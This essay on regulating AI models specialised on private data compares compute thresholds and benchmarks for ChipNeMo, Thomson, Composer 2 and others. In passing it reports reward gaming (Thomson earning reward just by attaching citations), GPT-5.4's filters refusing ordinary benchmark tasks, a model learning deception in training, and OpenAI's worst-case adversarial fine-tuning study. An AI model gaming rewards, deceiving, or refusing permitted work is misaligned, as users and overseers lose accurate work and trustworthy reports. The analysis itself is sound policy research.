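The risk of accidents is one of the best reasons to regulate how AI is used. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* compares AI harms to the flooding after Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. Governments responded with a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weak public services and crumbling infrastructure had contributed to the deaths along with the broken levee. Similarly, a model that adjusts temperatures in a chemical plant might cause an accident only if an alarm also failed and an operator missed the warning signs. Testing the model alone could not reveal that. The essay recommends that organisations deploying AI assess the risks of their own use and bring in outside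 experts, because companies lack independence. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that nobody can test a system in advance with every tool and in every setting, and calls for continuous evaluation in real use. These proposals suit a plant that wants to operate safely, but they would do much less about a thief who copies the plant's model.

### Whether use-based law acts too late

A law that punishes harmful use may apply only after people have died, and criminal penalties may do little to deter someone prepared to die in an attack. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to this kind of worry by calling for resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Much of what they propose would happen before an attack. Suppliers would screen orders for synthetic DNA,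 governments would track access to dangerous materials, and trusted experts would try to make dangerous compounds to find gaps in the controls.

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast these measures with what they call extraordinary interventions. They say an intervention needs more justification if it responds to harm that has not happened, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal processes of government. A legal duty on every company that trains a technical model would restrict many innocent companies because of what others might do, even if a legislature passed it in the normal way. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It eventually gave up these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

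Governments have not built many of the defences this reply depends on. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US record on resilience is "underwhelming", because the work requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. They still prefer resilience to restricting models, which they think would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months at most, since openly available models follow closely behind the best closed ones. That estimate concerns general models. If a specialised model's abilities come from secret records, there may be no open equivalent a few months later, so protecting the model and the records could delay the spread for much longer.

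Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object to relying on old laws written for other purposes and industries. They compare such laws to hasty software patches that make every later addition harder, and they want Congress to create a new expert agency. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that lawmakers can't foresee every use of a general model, and that users can't detect whether a model acquired a tendency to deceive in training. These two objections have less force against specialised models, whose uses are fewer and easier to list. Use-based law may therefore suit specialised models better than it suits frontier models, which are the focus of Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism.

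### The burden on ordinary industry

A rule for every model trained on technical data could reach thousands of manufacturers, hospitals and universities. It would apply to a hospital that adapts a model to its own scans and to a factory that uses one to predict when pumps will fail. Heim and Koessler warn that measuring compute again for every fine-tuned version, and perhaps repeating the tests, would be extremely burdensome and would bring in many more organisations. A factory that updated its model every month would have to go through this twelve times a year. Regulators would also have to read the results, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warns that they could become overwhelmed if too many models require close scrutiny. Cohere develops AI models and so has an interest in the rules.

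Such a rule might also require companies to disclose trade secrets. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's model or data. Officials can't judge a specialised model's danger from compute alone, because so much depends on what the model learned. They might need to test it themselves or examine its training records. Gupta and Reddie propose that companies supply samples of large proprietary datasets, but a useful sample from the chipmaker would contain parts of its circuit designs. A government collection of such samples would also attract thieves.

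Rules about use can be just as broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies whose AI made decisions affecting access to jobs, loans and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media. In both cases, whether the law targets the model or its use, the expense comes from covering too many people.

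The cost argument is convincing against a universal rule, but the main proposals for direct oversight are narrower. Gupta and Reddie would cover systems with an immediate capability to cause serious harm, and the 2023 order singled out one kind of data. A narrower rule still needs a way to identify the models it covers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties trigger legal duties, developers will have a reason not to look for them.

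### Facts that would settle much of the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about how much precaution a government should take, which no experiment can settle. Much of the rest depends on what specialised models can do and how much they cost.

If a few thousand dollars of compute and a downloaded base model are enough to make a useful specialised model, many people could make one, and a licensing system would be very hard to enforce. If good results also depend on rare data and experienced engineers, far fewer organisations could make one, and regulators might be able to deal with them individually.

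The case also depends on whether specialised models outperform general ones in their own fields. If they don't, frontier rules already cover the most capable tools, and a specialised model adds little danger. Pilz and colleagues mention small models from 2023 that beat GPT-4 in areas such as finance and coding assistance, but general models have improved greatly since then. A specialised model that stayed ahead of general models because of its private data would be much better evidence of a gap in the rules.

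Better performance is not necessarily dangerous, so the debate also depends on whether specialisation has already produced abilities that help people cause serious harm. Most writers on both sides argue from what could happen. Regulators would have a known hazard to act on if tests showed that specialised models give people such help, and repeated failures to find any would strengthen the case for leaving ordinary industry alone.

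Finally, authorities may be unable to find these models. Narayanan and Kapoor expect surveillance of data centres to become less practical as training gets cheaper, and a company that uses a model only in-house may leave few public traces of it. In that case, a duty to register such models would mainly burden the companies that chose to comply.

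## How a model is specialised on private data and what it costs in compute

The number of organisations that could make a useful specialised model depends on how much work it takes. A full project has six steps: choosing a base model, preparing the data, continuing pretraining, fine-tuning on expert examples, adding reinforcement learning where software can check the results, and adding retrieval. Many companies skip some of these. *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-documented engineering case, Nvidia's assistant for chip designers. The example is now dated, since its base models came from Meta's Llama 2 family and its main rival was the original GPT-4, both several generations old. But newer projects follow much the same steps and run into many of the same problems.

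### The base model and the data

Nvidia adapted three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using the same data. It then gave them four multiple-choice tests on the company's designs, its scripts, its bugs and general circuit knowledge. The average score rose by 6.5 percentage points for the smallest model, 10.7 for the middle one and 11.7 for the largest. The larger models gained more even though they started with higher scores.

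A company can get a better specialised model from the same records by switching to a better base model. Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal, tax and news material, did this close to half a dozen times while developing its own model, according to LawSites' *Thomson Reuters launches Thomson, its own proprietary LLM trained on Westlaw* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that the software company C3 AI has repeated its process across five generations of models.

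After filtering, Nvidia had 23.1 billion tokens of internal records, and it added some public text and code. It then halved the amount of design code and repeated the documentation up to four times, because it wanted the model to understand the field as well as imitate its code.

| Kind of data | Tokens collected (billions) | Tokens used in training (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Design source code | 11.9 | 5.9 |
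| Documentation | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| Bug summaries | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Verification code | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Other internal data | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Wikipedia and GitHub | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Total | 25.3 | 24.1 |

Nvidia filtered its records lightly, mainly by file type and length, because it believed most were high quality. Such light filtering would be risky in fields where old documents contain outdated facts. *IndustryLLM* (2026), which describes a 35-billion-parameter model for industrial purchasing, warns that fluent passages in industrial literature can contain obsolete standards or parameters outside the valid range. A filter based on length would not remove these passages, and a model trained on them could repeat the errors to an engineer.

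Accurate data can also make a model worse. In *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, Kini, Chandra and colleagues at Google (2026) describe adding step-by-step records of how a developer might carry out a change. They hoped this would improve the model's reasoning, but it made the finished model worse at calling software tools, which requires a precise format.

### Continued pretraining and what it can erase

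In continued pretraining, each wrong prediction of the next token leads to small changes throughout the model's weights. These changes can overwrite what the model learned in earlier training, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, has a large effect on the result. Nvidia kept it very low. When the researchers tried a rate 60 times higher on the smallest model, the model became worse at nearly everything except coding. Its average chip-design score was about 43% before any specialised training, and it rose to 49.8% at the low rate but dropped to 25.5% at the high one. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 44.6% to 26.6%.

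Google had a similar problem on a larger scale with Gemini for Google, a version of Gemini trained on about a trillion tokens, including internal code, reviews and logs. In the first attempt, the share of competitive programming problems the model solved fell from 16.6% to 1.3%, and its score on data science tasks from 45.8% to 11.9%. Kini and colleagues then mixed some of Gemini's original training data back in and started from a copy of Gemini saved before its pretraining had finished. The scores recovered to 12.0% and 39.0%, still below the original model's. A company that downloads someone else's finished weights usually has neither the original data nor such a copy, so it can't repair the damage in quite the same way.

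A developer can instead merge the specialised model with a compatible general one, in the simplest case by taking a weighted average of their weights. Deng, Bai and Ren (2024) found in *ChipAlign* that ChipNeMo had become poor at following instructions, such as a request to answer only from a supplied document. They used a more elaborate form of averaging to merge it with the chat version of Llama 2. This improved instruction-following by up to 26.6% on a standard test and left chip knowledge about the same. The merge took 43 minutes on an ordinary 48-core processor and involved no further training, so it would add almost nothing to a legal count of training compute.

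The original ChipNeMo paper reported no loss of general ability because its general tests measured only knowledge, common sense and coding. A company can miss damage to other abilities if it tests only those it expects to change.

Nvidia also tried a lighter method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. On the 13-billion-parameter model, full training raised the average chip-design score by 10.6 points. A small adapter raised it by 1.9 points, and one eight times larger raised it by 2.5. At least in this case, most of the benefit required training the whole model, which takes more memory and expertise.

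### Expert examples, rewards and retrieval

After continued pretraining, a model knows more about the field but may be bad at answering questions. Fine-tuning is meant to correct this. Nvidia's experts wrote 1,430 examples and mixed them with a much larger set of general conversations. With these examples, the 70-billion-parameter model could solve 49% of easy scripting tasks for an in-house tool within five attempts, up from 19%, but its ratings as a chatbot fell slightly. When the researchers trained the model on the expert examples more than once, it began to overfit, giving memorised answers to questions where they were irrelevant.

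Thomson Reuters left out a separate stage of this kind of fine-tuning because it eroded the model's general abilities too quickly. *Thomson*, the company's technical report by Chen, Parker and colleagues, describes instead training the model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This suits engineering tasks when a program can check the work by running a script or simulating a circuit. ChipNeMo's 2023 recipe did not include this stage. Thomson Reuters used reinforcement learning to teach its model to cite sources, and other models checked whether each cited document supported the claim. During training of the smaller version, the share of claims with proper support rose from 47% to 65%. The share with no citation fell from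 13% to about 1%, partly because the model could earn some reward just by attaching a citation. Irrelevant citations fell much less, from 19% to 14%. An engineering model could similarly learn to pass a weak simulation test without producing a sound design.

Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. To use it, Nvidia split 1,800 documents into 67,000 short passages, and its software gave the model the eight that best matched each question. Retrieval helps most when a single passage contains the answer. It raised ChipNeMo's success on easy in-house scripts from 49% to 77%, but lowered its score on hard ones from 3.6 to 2.3 out of 10. Lorica describes a private programming system at C3 AI that general models had not been trained on. With retrieval alone, they passed only 11% of its coding tests. With agents and tools, frontier models passed about 60%, but each response took around two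 minutes.

### ChipNeMo against GPT-4

Nvidia compared its largest model with GPT-4 on answering engineers' questions, writing scripts for design software, and summarising and assigning bugs. People rated the answers, bug summaries and bug assignments on a seven-point scale.

| Task | ChipNeMo 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' questions, no retrieval | 5.12 | 2.84 |
| Engineers' questions, with retrieval | 5.68 | 4.52 |
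| Easy scripts, in-house tool | 49% | 0% |
| Easy scripts, commercial tool | 45% | 20% |
| Hard scripts, in-house tool (out of 10) | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Hard scripts, commercial tool (out of 10) | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Technical summary of a bug | 5.05 | 6.30 |
| Choosing who should fix a bug | 4.27 | 6.00 |

The ratings for engineers' questions come from the version of ChipNeMo without the expert examples, which did better at that task. The tests were small, with 88 questions, 30 bugs and 25 hard scripts for each tool.

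ChipNeMo outperformed GPT-4 where the answer depended on facts that only Nvidia had. GPT-4 scored zero on scripts for the in-house tool because it didn't know the tool's commands. Nvidia reports how ChipNeMo did when given descriptions of those commands, but not how GPT-4 did with them, so the scripting comparison probably overstates how much training was needed. On engineers' questions, giving both models the documents through retrieval cut ChipNeMo's lead roughly in half. GPT-4 was better at summarising bugs, which mostly requires careful reading.

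Multiple-choice tests showed the same pattern. ChipNeMo scored 76.6% on questions about Nvidia's own designs, compared with 58.4% for GPT-4, but GPT-4 led by 79.0% to 71.7% on general circuit design. Specialisation gave the smaller model a lot of private information but did not make it better than GPT-4 in that area. If the same holds for weapons or chemical data, the main danger would be that a model reveals what its owner already knows. However, this inference rests on one chip-design system from 2023, which is weak evidence.

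### The compute ChipNeMo added

The formula C ≈ 6ND gives the compute that continued pretraining added to the largest model:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (24.1 × 10^9) ≈ 1.0 × 10^22 FLOP

Meta had trained the base model on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the same formula. Nvidia therefore added about 1.2% to the compute already used. The paper's hardware figures are consistent with this. Continued pretraining took 20,500 hours of processor time, while Meta had used 1,720,320 hours on the same type of chip. Fine-tuning added only 840 hours.

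Cumulative training compute was about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This is above the EU's indicative figure for a general-purpose model, but the base model had already passed that figure before Nvidia trained it further. Nvidia would have had to train on about 28 times as many tokens to reach the EU's one-third threshold for modified models.

### A 2026 model with published figures

Thomson Reuters has published enough to repeat the calculation for a current model. Thomson is a legal and tax model, so it can only suggest what an engineering model of similar size would need. Its larger version started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and went through 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining. About a third of that was the company's own documents, a third was synthetic text based on them, and a third was general material to limit forgetting. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* gives its size as 397 billion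 parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token. The formula uses the active number:

6 × (17 × 10^9) × (200 × 10^9) ≈ 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP

Chen and colleagues estimate 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the same stage, about 12 times as much. They multiplied the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and an assumed 85% utilisation. But processing 200 billion tokens in that time would require only about 7% of the chips' peak speed. The token-based formula omits some operations, though probably not enough to explain the difference. The 85% figure comes from training the smaller model and may measure how long the chips were busy rather than how much arithmetic they did. The two compute estimates can't both meet the European Commission's 30% accuracy standard.

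The company's total for all stages is 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Reinforcement learning accounts for about 44% of that, and for more than half of the chip-hours, counting the chips that ran the grading models. In ChipNeMo, the stages after continued pretraining used a negligible share of the compute. A regulator who estimated a modern project's compute from the size of its private dataset would miss a large part of it.

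The base model's compute is harder to establish because the exact amount of training data is not public. Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on considerably more data than its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5 signals that China's open-weight AI race is far from slowing down*. The previous generation used about 36 trillion tokens. If Qwen3.5 used at least that many, the base model required at least 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and Thomson's cumulative total is at least 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The table gives each amount as a percentage of the legal threshold, using Thomson Reuters's own higher figure for the compute it added.

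| Threshold | ChipNeMo, added | ChipNeMo, with base | Thomson, added | Thomson, with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose model, 10^23 FLOP | 10% | 850% | 460% | At least 4,100% |
| EU modification rule, one third of base compute | 3.6% | Does not apply | At most 38% | Does not apply |
| EU systemic risk, 10^25 FLOP | 0.1% | 8.5% | 4.6% | At least 41% |
| California, New York and Illinois, 10^26 | 0.01% | 0.85% | 0.46% | At least 4.1% |

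Chen and colleagues conclude that Thomson falls outside the EU's systemic-risk tier, but they compare the threshold of 10^25 FLOP only with the compute they added. The conclusion probably still holds when the base model's training compute is included, since Alibaba would have had to use more than 90 trillion tokens for the total to reach the threshold. However, the margin is much narrower than in their comparison.

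The counting method could also determine whether the company is a provider under EU law. If nobody could estimate Alibaba's compute, the one-third rule would fall back on a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Thomson's continued pretraining is below that threshold by the formula, but more than seven times the threshold by the company's method.

Some companies train the whole model themselves. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes a large international technology company that pretrained a 92-billion-parameter coding model, which now serves more than 100,000 of its developers. If every parameter is active, a model of this size would pass 10^23 FLOP after about 180 billion tokens and 10^25 after about 18 trillion. The company could not rely on the one-third rule, because all the compute is its own, and neither could Google when it specialises Gemini. Private models made by the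 largest technology companies may therefore come much closer to the thresholds than ChipNeMo did, or pass them.

### Where the money goes

Thomson Reuters says the larger model's final training run took about three weeks and cost under $450,000 in computing. It puts the cost of the whole project at about $40 million over two years, including staff, experts, outside partners and computing, so the final run accounted for about 1% of the total.

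Staff probably account for a large share. Lorica reports a core team of roughly 30 scientists and engineers. If each cost $300,000 a year, which is only an assumption, two years of their work would come to $18 million, or 40 times the cost of the final run.

Data preparation was expensive too. The company and a specialist partner started with more than 19 trillion tokens of public and private text and discarded over 98% of it. The work included finding the material, checking that the company had the right to use it, removing duplicates and deciding on the mixture. The team also had to run many smaller experiments to find good settings. The $40 million includes the computing costs of these experiments, but the $450,000 does not.

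Specialising a model can also require expert judgement, which more compute can't supply. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026), the company's own account, describes senior lawyers working full-time for months to list what a correct answer to a hard question must contain. Other lawyers spent thousands of hours choosing between the model's answers. Experts also disagree. In one outside study it cites, three lawyers who marked the same answers out of ten differed by nearly two points on average. If the company had trained on such marks without resolving the differences, the model would have learned an average of several standards.

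Evaluation also required expert time. The company's specialists prepared more than 11,000 test items across 20 internal tests, because public tests didn't cover much of the work and may already be in other models' training data. Without such tests, a team can't tell whether a change helped or whether the model is losing existing abilities. Even with them, Thomson's coding score fell from its base model's 43.9% to 39.9%, and its score for general factual accuracy fell from 76.2% to 73.7%.

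Kardos-Nyheim concludes that "The compute is not the binding constraint" and that the data and the people who understand it are. Thomson Reuters has a commercial reason to say this because it sells access to both, but its spending supports the claim. The same is probably true of many engineering companies, though their checking costs would differ. Checking a circuit or a script with software can cost less than having a lawyer check a legal opinion, while a physical test of an engine or a chemical process may cost far more.

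A specialised model could cost less than $40 million. Much of that sum paid for tools and methods that Thomson Reuters can use again. Chen and colleagues say that both versions of Thomson took three months from the first experiments with the Qwen3.5 base model. The company also wanted a dependable product with broad abilities. A small group that needed help with one dangerous task might accept a model that wrote bad code and often failed to follow instructions, and could skip much of the testing. The group would still need the private data and someone able to recognise a correct answer, unless it stole the weights of a finished model.

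## Whether specialised models outperform general frontier models

A specialised model trained on private records will often beat a general model that has never seen them. That comparison is a weak test, because the owner could also give the general model those records, along with tools for searching them and checking its work. Nvidia's ChipNeMo lost about half its lead over GPT-4 on engineers' questions once both models had the company's documents. A better test gives a small specialised model and the best general model the same documents and tools, then compares them on tasks that depend on private data.

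If the specialised model still does clearly better, its training has produced an ability that no frontier developer has tested for, and someone could copy the file that contains it.

### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt at a specialised language model, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg trained from scratch. The company collected 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text, and used 569 billion of these in training. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, training took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, above the figure the EU later chose as its indicative test for a general-purpose model.

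Most of the financial text was not secret. Web pages made up 42% of the whole collection, while articles and analysis by Bloomberg's own staff made up 0.7%. The project therefore tested whether training on a large amount of text from one field helps, and could show little about private knowledge.

BloombergGPT beat earlier general models, including one more than three times its size, on most financial tasks, but it soon lost its lead. Within months, researchers at Queen's University and J.P. Morgan compared its published scores with those of GPT-4 and of small models that other researchers had trained for a single task (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*). The last row below gives the percentage of correct answers. The other rows give F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both missed and false answers.

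| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences from financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular subject | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sorting commodity headlines | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Chains of questions about financial figures | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4's lead was largest on the questions about figures, which require several steps of reasoning and arithmetic. The small models did best at sorting headlines and finding names. The name-finder, a simple statistical model, scored 83 only because its training documents resembled the test documents. A version trained on general text scored 17.

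Li and colleagues had no commercial stake in either model that would explain these results, but the tests were public, so GPT-4 may have been trained on some of the material. In this comparison, training on a large amount of text from one field did not make up for a weaker model. The comparison does not show what happens when the general model lacks the knowledge altogether.

### A private programming system

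C3 AI has reported the clearest recent win for a small specialised model, on its private programming system. *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models* (Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 97 tasks. Each task gave the model an empty function and a description of what the function should do, and software then checked the finished code.

The general models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, passed 11% with a single search of the documentation and 60–61% as agents working in steps with tools. C3 AI's own 27-billion-parameter model, Narwhal, passed 74% and answered in under a second instead of about two minutes.

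These figures come from the seller, and the sample is small. Narwhal completed about 72 tasks and the best competing agent about 59. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on the difference, which is roughly the size of the difference. C3 AI also designed the tools that the general models used. It did not report how Narwhal performed with the same tools, or how its base model performed before training on C3 AI's code.

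The gap between 11% and 60% is more informative. The same general models did far better when they could search repeatedly and use tools, so a company that tries only simple retrieval may greatly underestimate them. Narwhal's advantage in speed looks more secure than its advantage in accuracy.

### Drawing level with the frontier

Two larger specialised models, Composer 2 and Thomson, have come close to the best general models without clearly passing them. Composer 2 is made by Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI, and Thomson is the legal and tax model. In the tests below, the general models had access to the same materials and tools as the specialised model.

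| Test | Specialised model | Its base model | Best closed general model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench, coding | 61.3 | 36.0 | 63.9 (GPT-5.4) |
| Legal research | 88.9 | 87.3 | 90.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| Tax research | 82.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| Harvey's legal agent benchmark | 85.7 | 70.6 | 86.9 (Opus 4.8) |

The coding figures come from Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor took the tasks from its own engineers' work, so they are less likely to appear in public training data. The instructions were short, but the required changes had a median length of 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests. Composer 2 had a further advantage because Cursor had trained it in the agent software used for the test. GPT-5.4 still scored slightly higher than Composer 2, but Composer 2 beat Opus 4.6, which scored 58.2.

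Composer 2 improved on its base model by 25 points in Cursor's test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public coding test, it scored 73.7. The base model scored 65.1 in Cursor's software, but its developer reports a score of 73.0. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect greater skill with Cursor's tools, which is valuable to Cursor, rather than better programming ability.

The ranking of the next version, Composer 2.5, also depended on the test. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, it came third behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on several independent coding tests, but first on CursorBench when every model used its default settings.

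To test Thomson, Chen and colleagues ran every model in the same research software, with tools for searching licensed sources that are not on the open web. Legal specialists wrote 53 questions and listed what a good answer to each should contain. The language model GPT-4.1 then graded the models' reports, mainly on completeness and whether their citations supported their claims. This is close to the comparison needed to resolve the dispute, and specialised training made only a small difference. Thomson scored 1.6 points more than its unadapted base model. GLM-5.2, a general open-weight model that Thomson Reuters had not trained, scored 89.0, which was 0.1 points more than Thomson.

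Training helped much more on the benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, where Thomson scored 15 points higher than its base model but still finished just behind Opus 4.8.

Composer 2 and the main version of Thomson are both large models. Composer 2 has about a trillion parameters, more than twice as many as Thomson. Thomson Reuters also trained a smaller version with 35 billion parameters. It scored 90.2 on questions written by legal practitioners, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 85.4. But it fell well behind Opus 4.8 on longer tasks, scoring 85.0 on legal research and 73.4 on Harvey's benchmark.

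### A blind test with unequal access

Thomson Reuters also ran a study in which 35 attorney editors asked more than 3,000 questions of the kind they might ask at work. They compared pairs of answers without knowing which system produced each. On legal questions, they preferred Thomson to each of five OpenAI and Anthropic models in 54–64% of comparisons, and preferred the rival in 26–33%.

These results look better for specialisation than the automated tests, but Thomson could search the company's legal databases while the competing systems could search only the web. The editors rated Thomson 5.1 to 9.5 points higher for completeness, but their ratings for legal soundness were much closer, from 1.2 points lower to 2.4 points higher. Access to the legal databases would probably make a system's answers more complete even if its model were not specialised.

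The editors in the study also compared Thomson with a version without its legal tools. They preferred the full system on 57% of legal questions and the reduced one on 24%. That margin is similar to Thomson's margin over its rivals, so access to the databases could account for much of its lead. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the study as a comparison of complete systems.

Thomson Reuters' advertising is less careful. *Meet Thomson* claims first place on PRBench Legal Hard, a set of difficult professional questions, but the technical report shows Thomson leading Opus 4.8 on that test by 31.6% to 31.5%. The page quotes favourable comments from two law professors who tried the model, and states that academic partners are still benchmarking it independently.

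### What the sellers use their models for

Thomson Reuters uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for most of the AI processing in CoCounsel, its legal product. Lorica reports that the company's own model, Thomson, handles about 5 to 10%. Thomson mainly reviews large collections of documents, such as the contracts involved in a merger.

Cost is a good reason for that division. CoCounsel's document review feature can answer up to 100 questions about each of 10,000 documents, for a total of up to a million answers. At that volume, a small saving on each answer may be worth more than a slight improvement in quality. Cursor advertises the same advantage on its *Composer* page, where it calls the model its "most price efficient coding model".

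The company has only begun to introduce Thomson, so the model's share of the work is an imperfect measure of its ability. Still, a business can have good reasons to specialise a model that is no better than frontier models, so the number of private models is poor evidence that specialisation produces exceptional abilities.

### OpenAI's fine-tuned open model

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, its researchers tested how capable an attacker could make the model in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had good technical skills and a compute budget of at least a million dollars. They fine-tuned the model for each field and compared it with o3, a stronger closed model that OpenAI had already released.

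The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On average, it performed about as well as o3 across four tests from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group. In cybersecurity, o3 matched or beat every version. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the company's "High" capability level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

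This is evidence that fine-tuning does not easily make a smaller model outperform frontier models. However, the researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning and did not give the model a large archive of unpublished records. They acknowledge that further pretraining might have improved it more.

The results from Cursor and Thomson Reuters in 2026 are more favourable to specialisation. Both companies started with stronger open models, added continued pretraining to reinforcement learning, and came within a few points of the best closed models on the companies' own tests. Neither company works in a hazardous field, so the results don't show that the same would happen in biology or cybersecurity. But they are reason to doubt that a 2025 test of one open model still reflects what fine-tuning can achieve.

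### When specialisation should win

Training on private data should help most when the necessary knowledge is absent from public sources and spread across many records. A programmer working in C3 AI's system needs to know many of its rules at once, but a single search returns only a few passages. Training can teach a model patterns that run through the whole codebase. If the answer is in one recent test report, retrieval should work better, because the company can add the report without retraining the model.

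Unusual data formats also favour specialised models. A general language model may handle a written fault report well but perform poorly on raw vibration readings or the geometry of a machine part. A model designed for a particular kind of data, as ESM3 was for proteins, can use structure that is hard to express in words. But a general model can call a specialised one as a tool, so the strongest system may use both.

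Specialised models also benefit when their answers are easy to check reliably, because developers can then use reinforcement learning on a large scale. Cursor trained Composer 2 on simulated coding sessions in which software could run the resulting code. C3 AI used another language model to grade answers against detailed criteria, and Narwhal's score on questions kept out of training rose from 65% to 83%. Delgoshaie and colleagues found that defining a correct answer was harder than choosing an algorithm. Fields that depend on physical tests lack this advantage unless they have accurate simulators.

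Specialised models make more economic sense at high volume. Chen and colleagues ran Thomson's base model several times on each question and had it combine the attempts into one answer. It averaged 71.2 across four groups of tests, close to the 71.9 that Thomson, the specialised model, achieved in a single attempt at roughly a quarter of the running cost. That saving would matter to a company with millions of questions, but someone who needed one answer could pay for the extra attempts.

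### When it should lose

Specialised training helps less when a task also demands broad reasoning. Thomson scored 39.9 on general coding tests, against 57.4 for Opus 4.8, and trailed it by about five points on general reasoning. Wallace and colleagues found that most of their model's failures in cybersecurity came from weaknesses in general skills. The model managed its time badly, mishandled tools and abandoned promising approaches, and more knowledge of cybersecurity did little to correct these faults. A long engineering project could expose similar weaknesses even in a model that knew the company's designs well.

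General models also improve quickly. Chen and colleagues estimate that their training was equivalent to up to seven months of progress by the leading developers. If that holds in other fields, a specialised model that its owner never updates could lose its advantage in less than a year. The owner can repeat the training on a better base model, as C3 AI has done, but must then keep paying for new training. Knowledge that stays secret should give a longer-lasting advantage than better general skills, at least over models that can't search the same records.

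Many organisations can't choose freely between specialised and frontier models. A defence agency may be forbidden to send its records to an outside provider, so it has to choose between a specialised model and an unadapted one that it can run itself. For that agency, a specialised model's gains over its base model matter more than its small gaps with GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.8. An improvement like Composer 2's 25 points on CursorBench would be substantial, though the agency could also get part of the benefit from better tools.

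Refusals also affect how much help a model gives. During Cursor's tests, OpenAI's safety filters blocked GPT-5.4 on five tasks from Terminal-Bench, an ordinary public test of computer skills. A person with a harmful purpose might get more help from a weaker model that never refuses than from a better one that does. Two models that perform equally well on harmless tests may therefore differ in how dangerous they are.

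### An experiment that would settle the question

Thomson Reuters has tested rival models with its own research tools and, separately, had experts compare answers blind. A convincing experiment would combine the two, giving Opus 4.8 and other leading models the same legal databases as Thomson before the experts judged the answers.

An engineering company could run a similar experiment with its private designs and test results. It would train a specialised model on records up to a certain date, then test it on tasks from projects completed after that date. It would give the same tasks, records, search tools and simulators to the specialised model, the base model before specialised training, and the best available general model. Each model would also attempt the tasks without the records, to separate what it had learned from what it could look up. The company would need an agreement with the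 general model's provider to keep its data secure. It would also have to let the general model work as an agent instead of limiting it to a single search.

Outside engineers would judge the results without knowing which model produced them, and physical tests would check a sample of the designs. Several engineers should judge each result, since experts often disagree. If the models succeeded on about 65% of tasks, reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points between them could take around 350 tasks per model, more than three times as many as C3 AI used. The company should also publish the time and money each model needed, so that readers can distinguish savings from better results.

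## Evidence from biological and chemical models

Biologists and chemists have published parts of such an experiment. They have openly described hundreds of specialised models and, in a few cases, made what a model designed and tested whether it worked. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, most of them from universities. About 58% come with open code for running them and 46% with their training data, so outsiders can study them far more closely than they can study a chipmaker's assistant.

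Most of these models are small, with tens of millions to a few billion parameters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found training compute figures for only a minority of them, ranging from about 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Even the top of that range is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Epoch AI knows little about the models that drug and biotechnology companies build for themselves, which are the closest counterparts to private engineering models. Biology therefore offers fairly good evidence about what small specialised models can do, but weaker evidence about what secret data adds to them.

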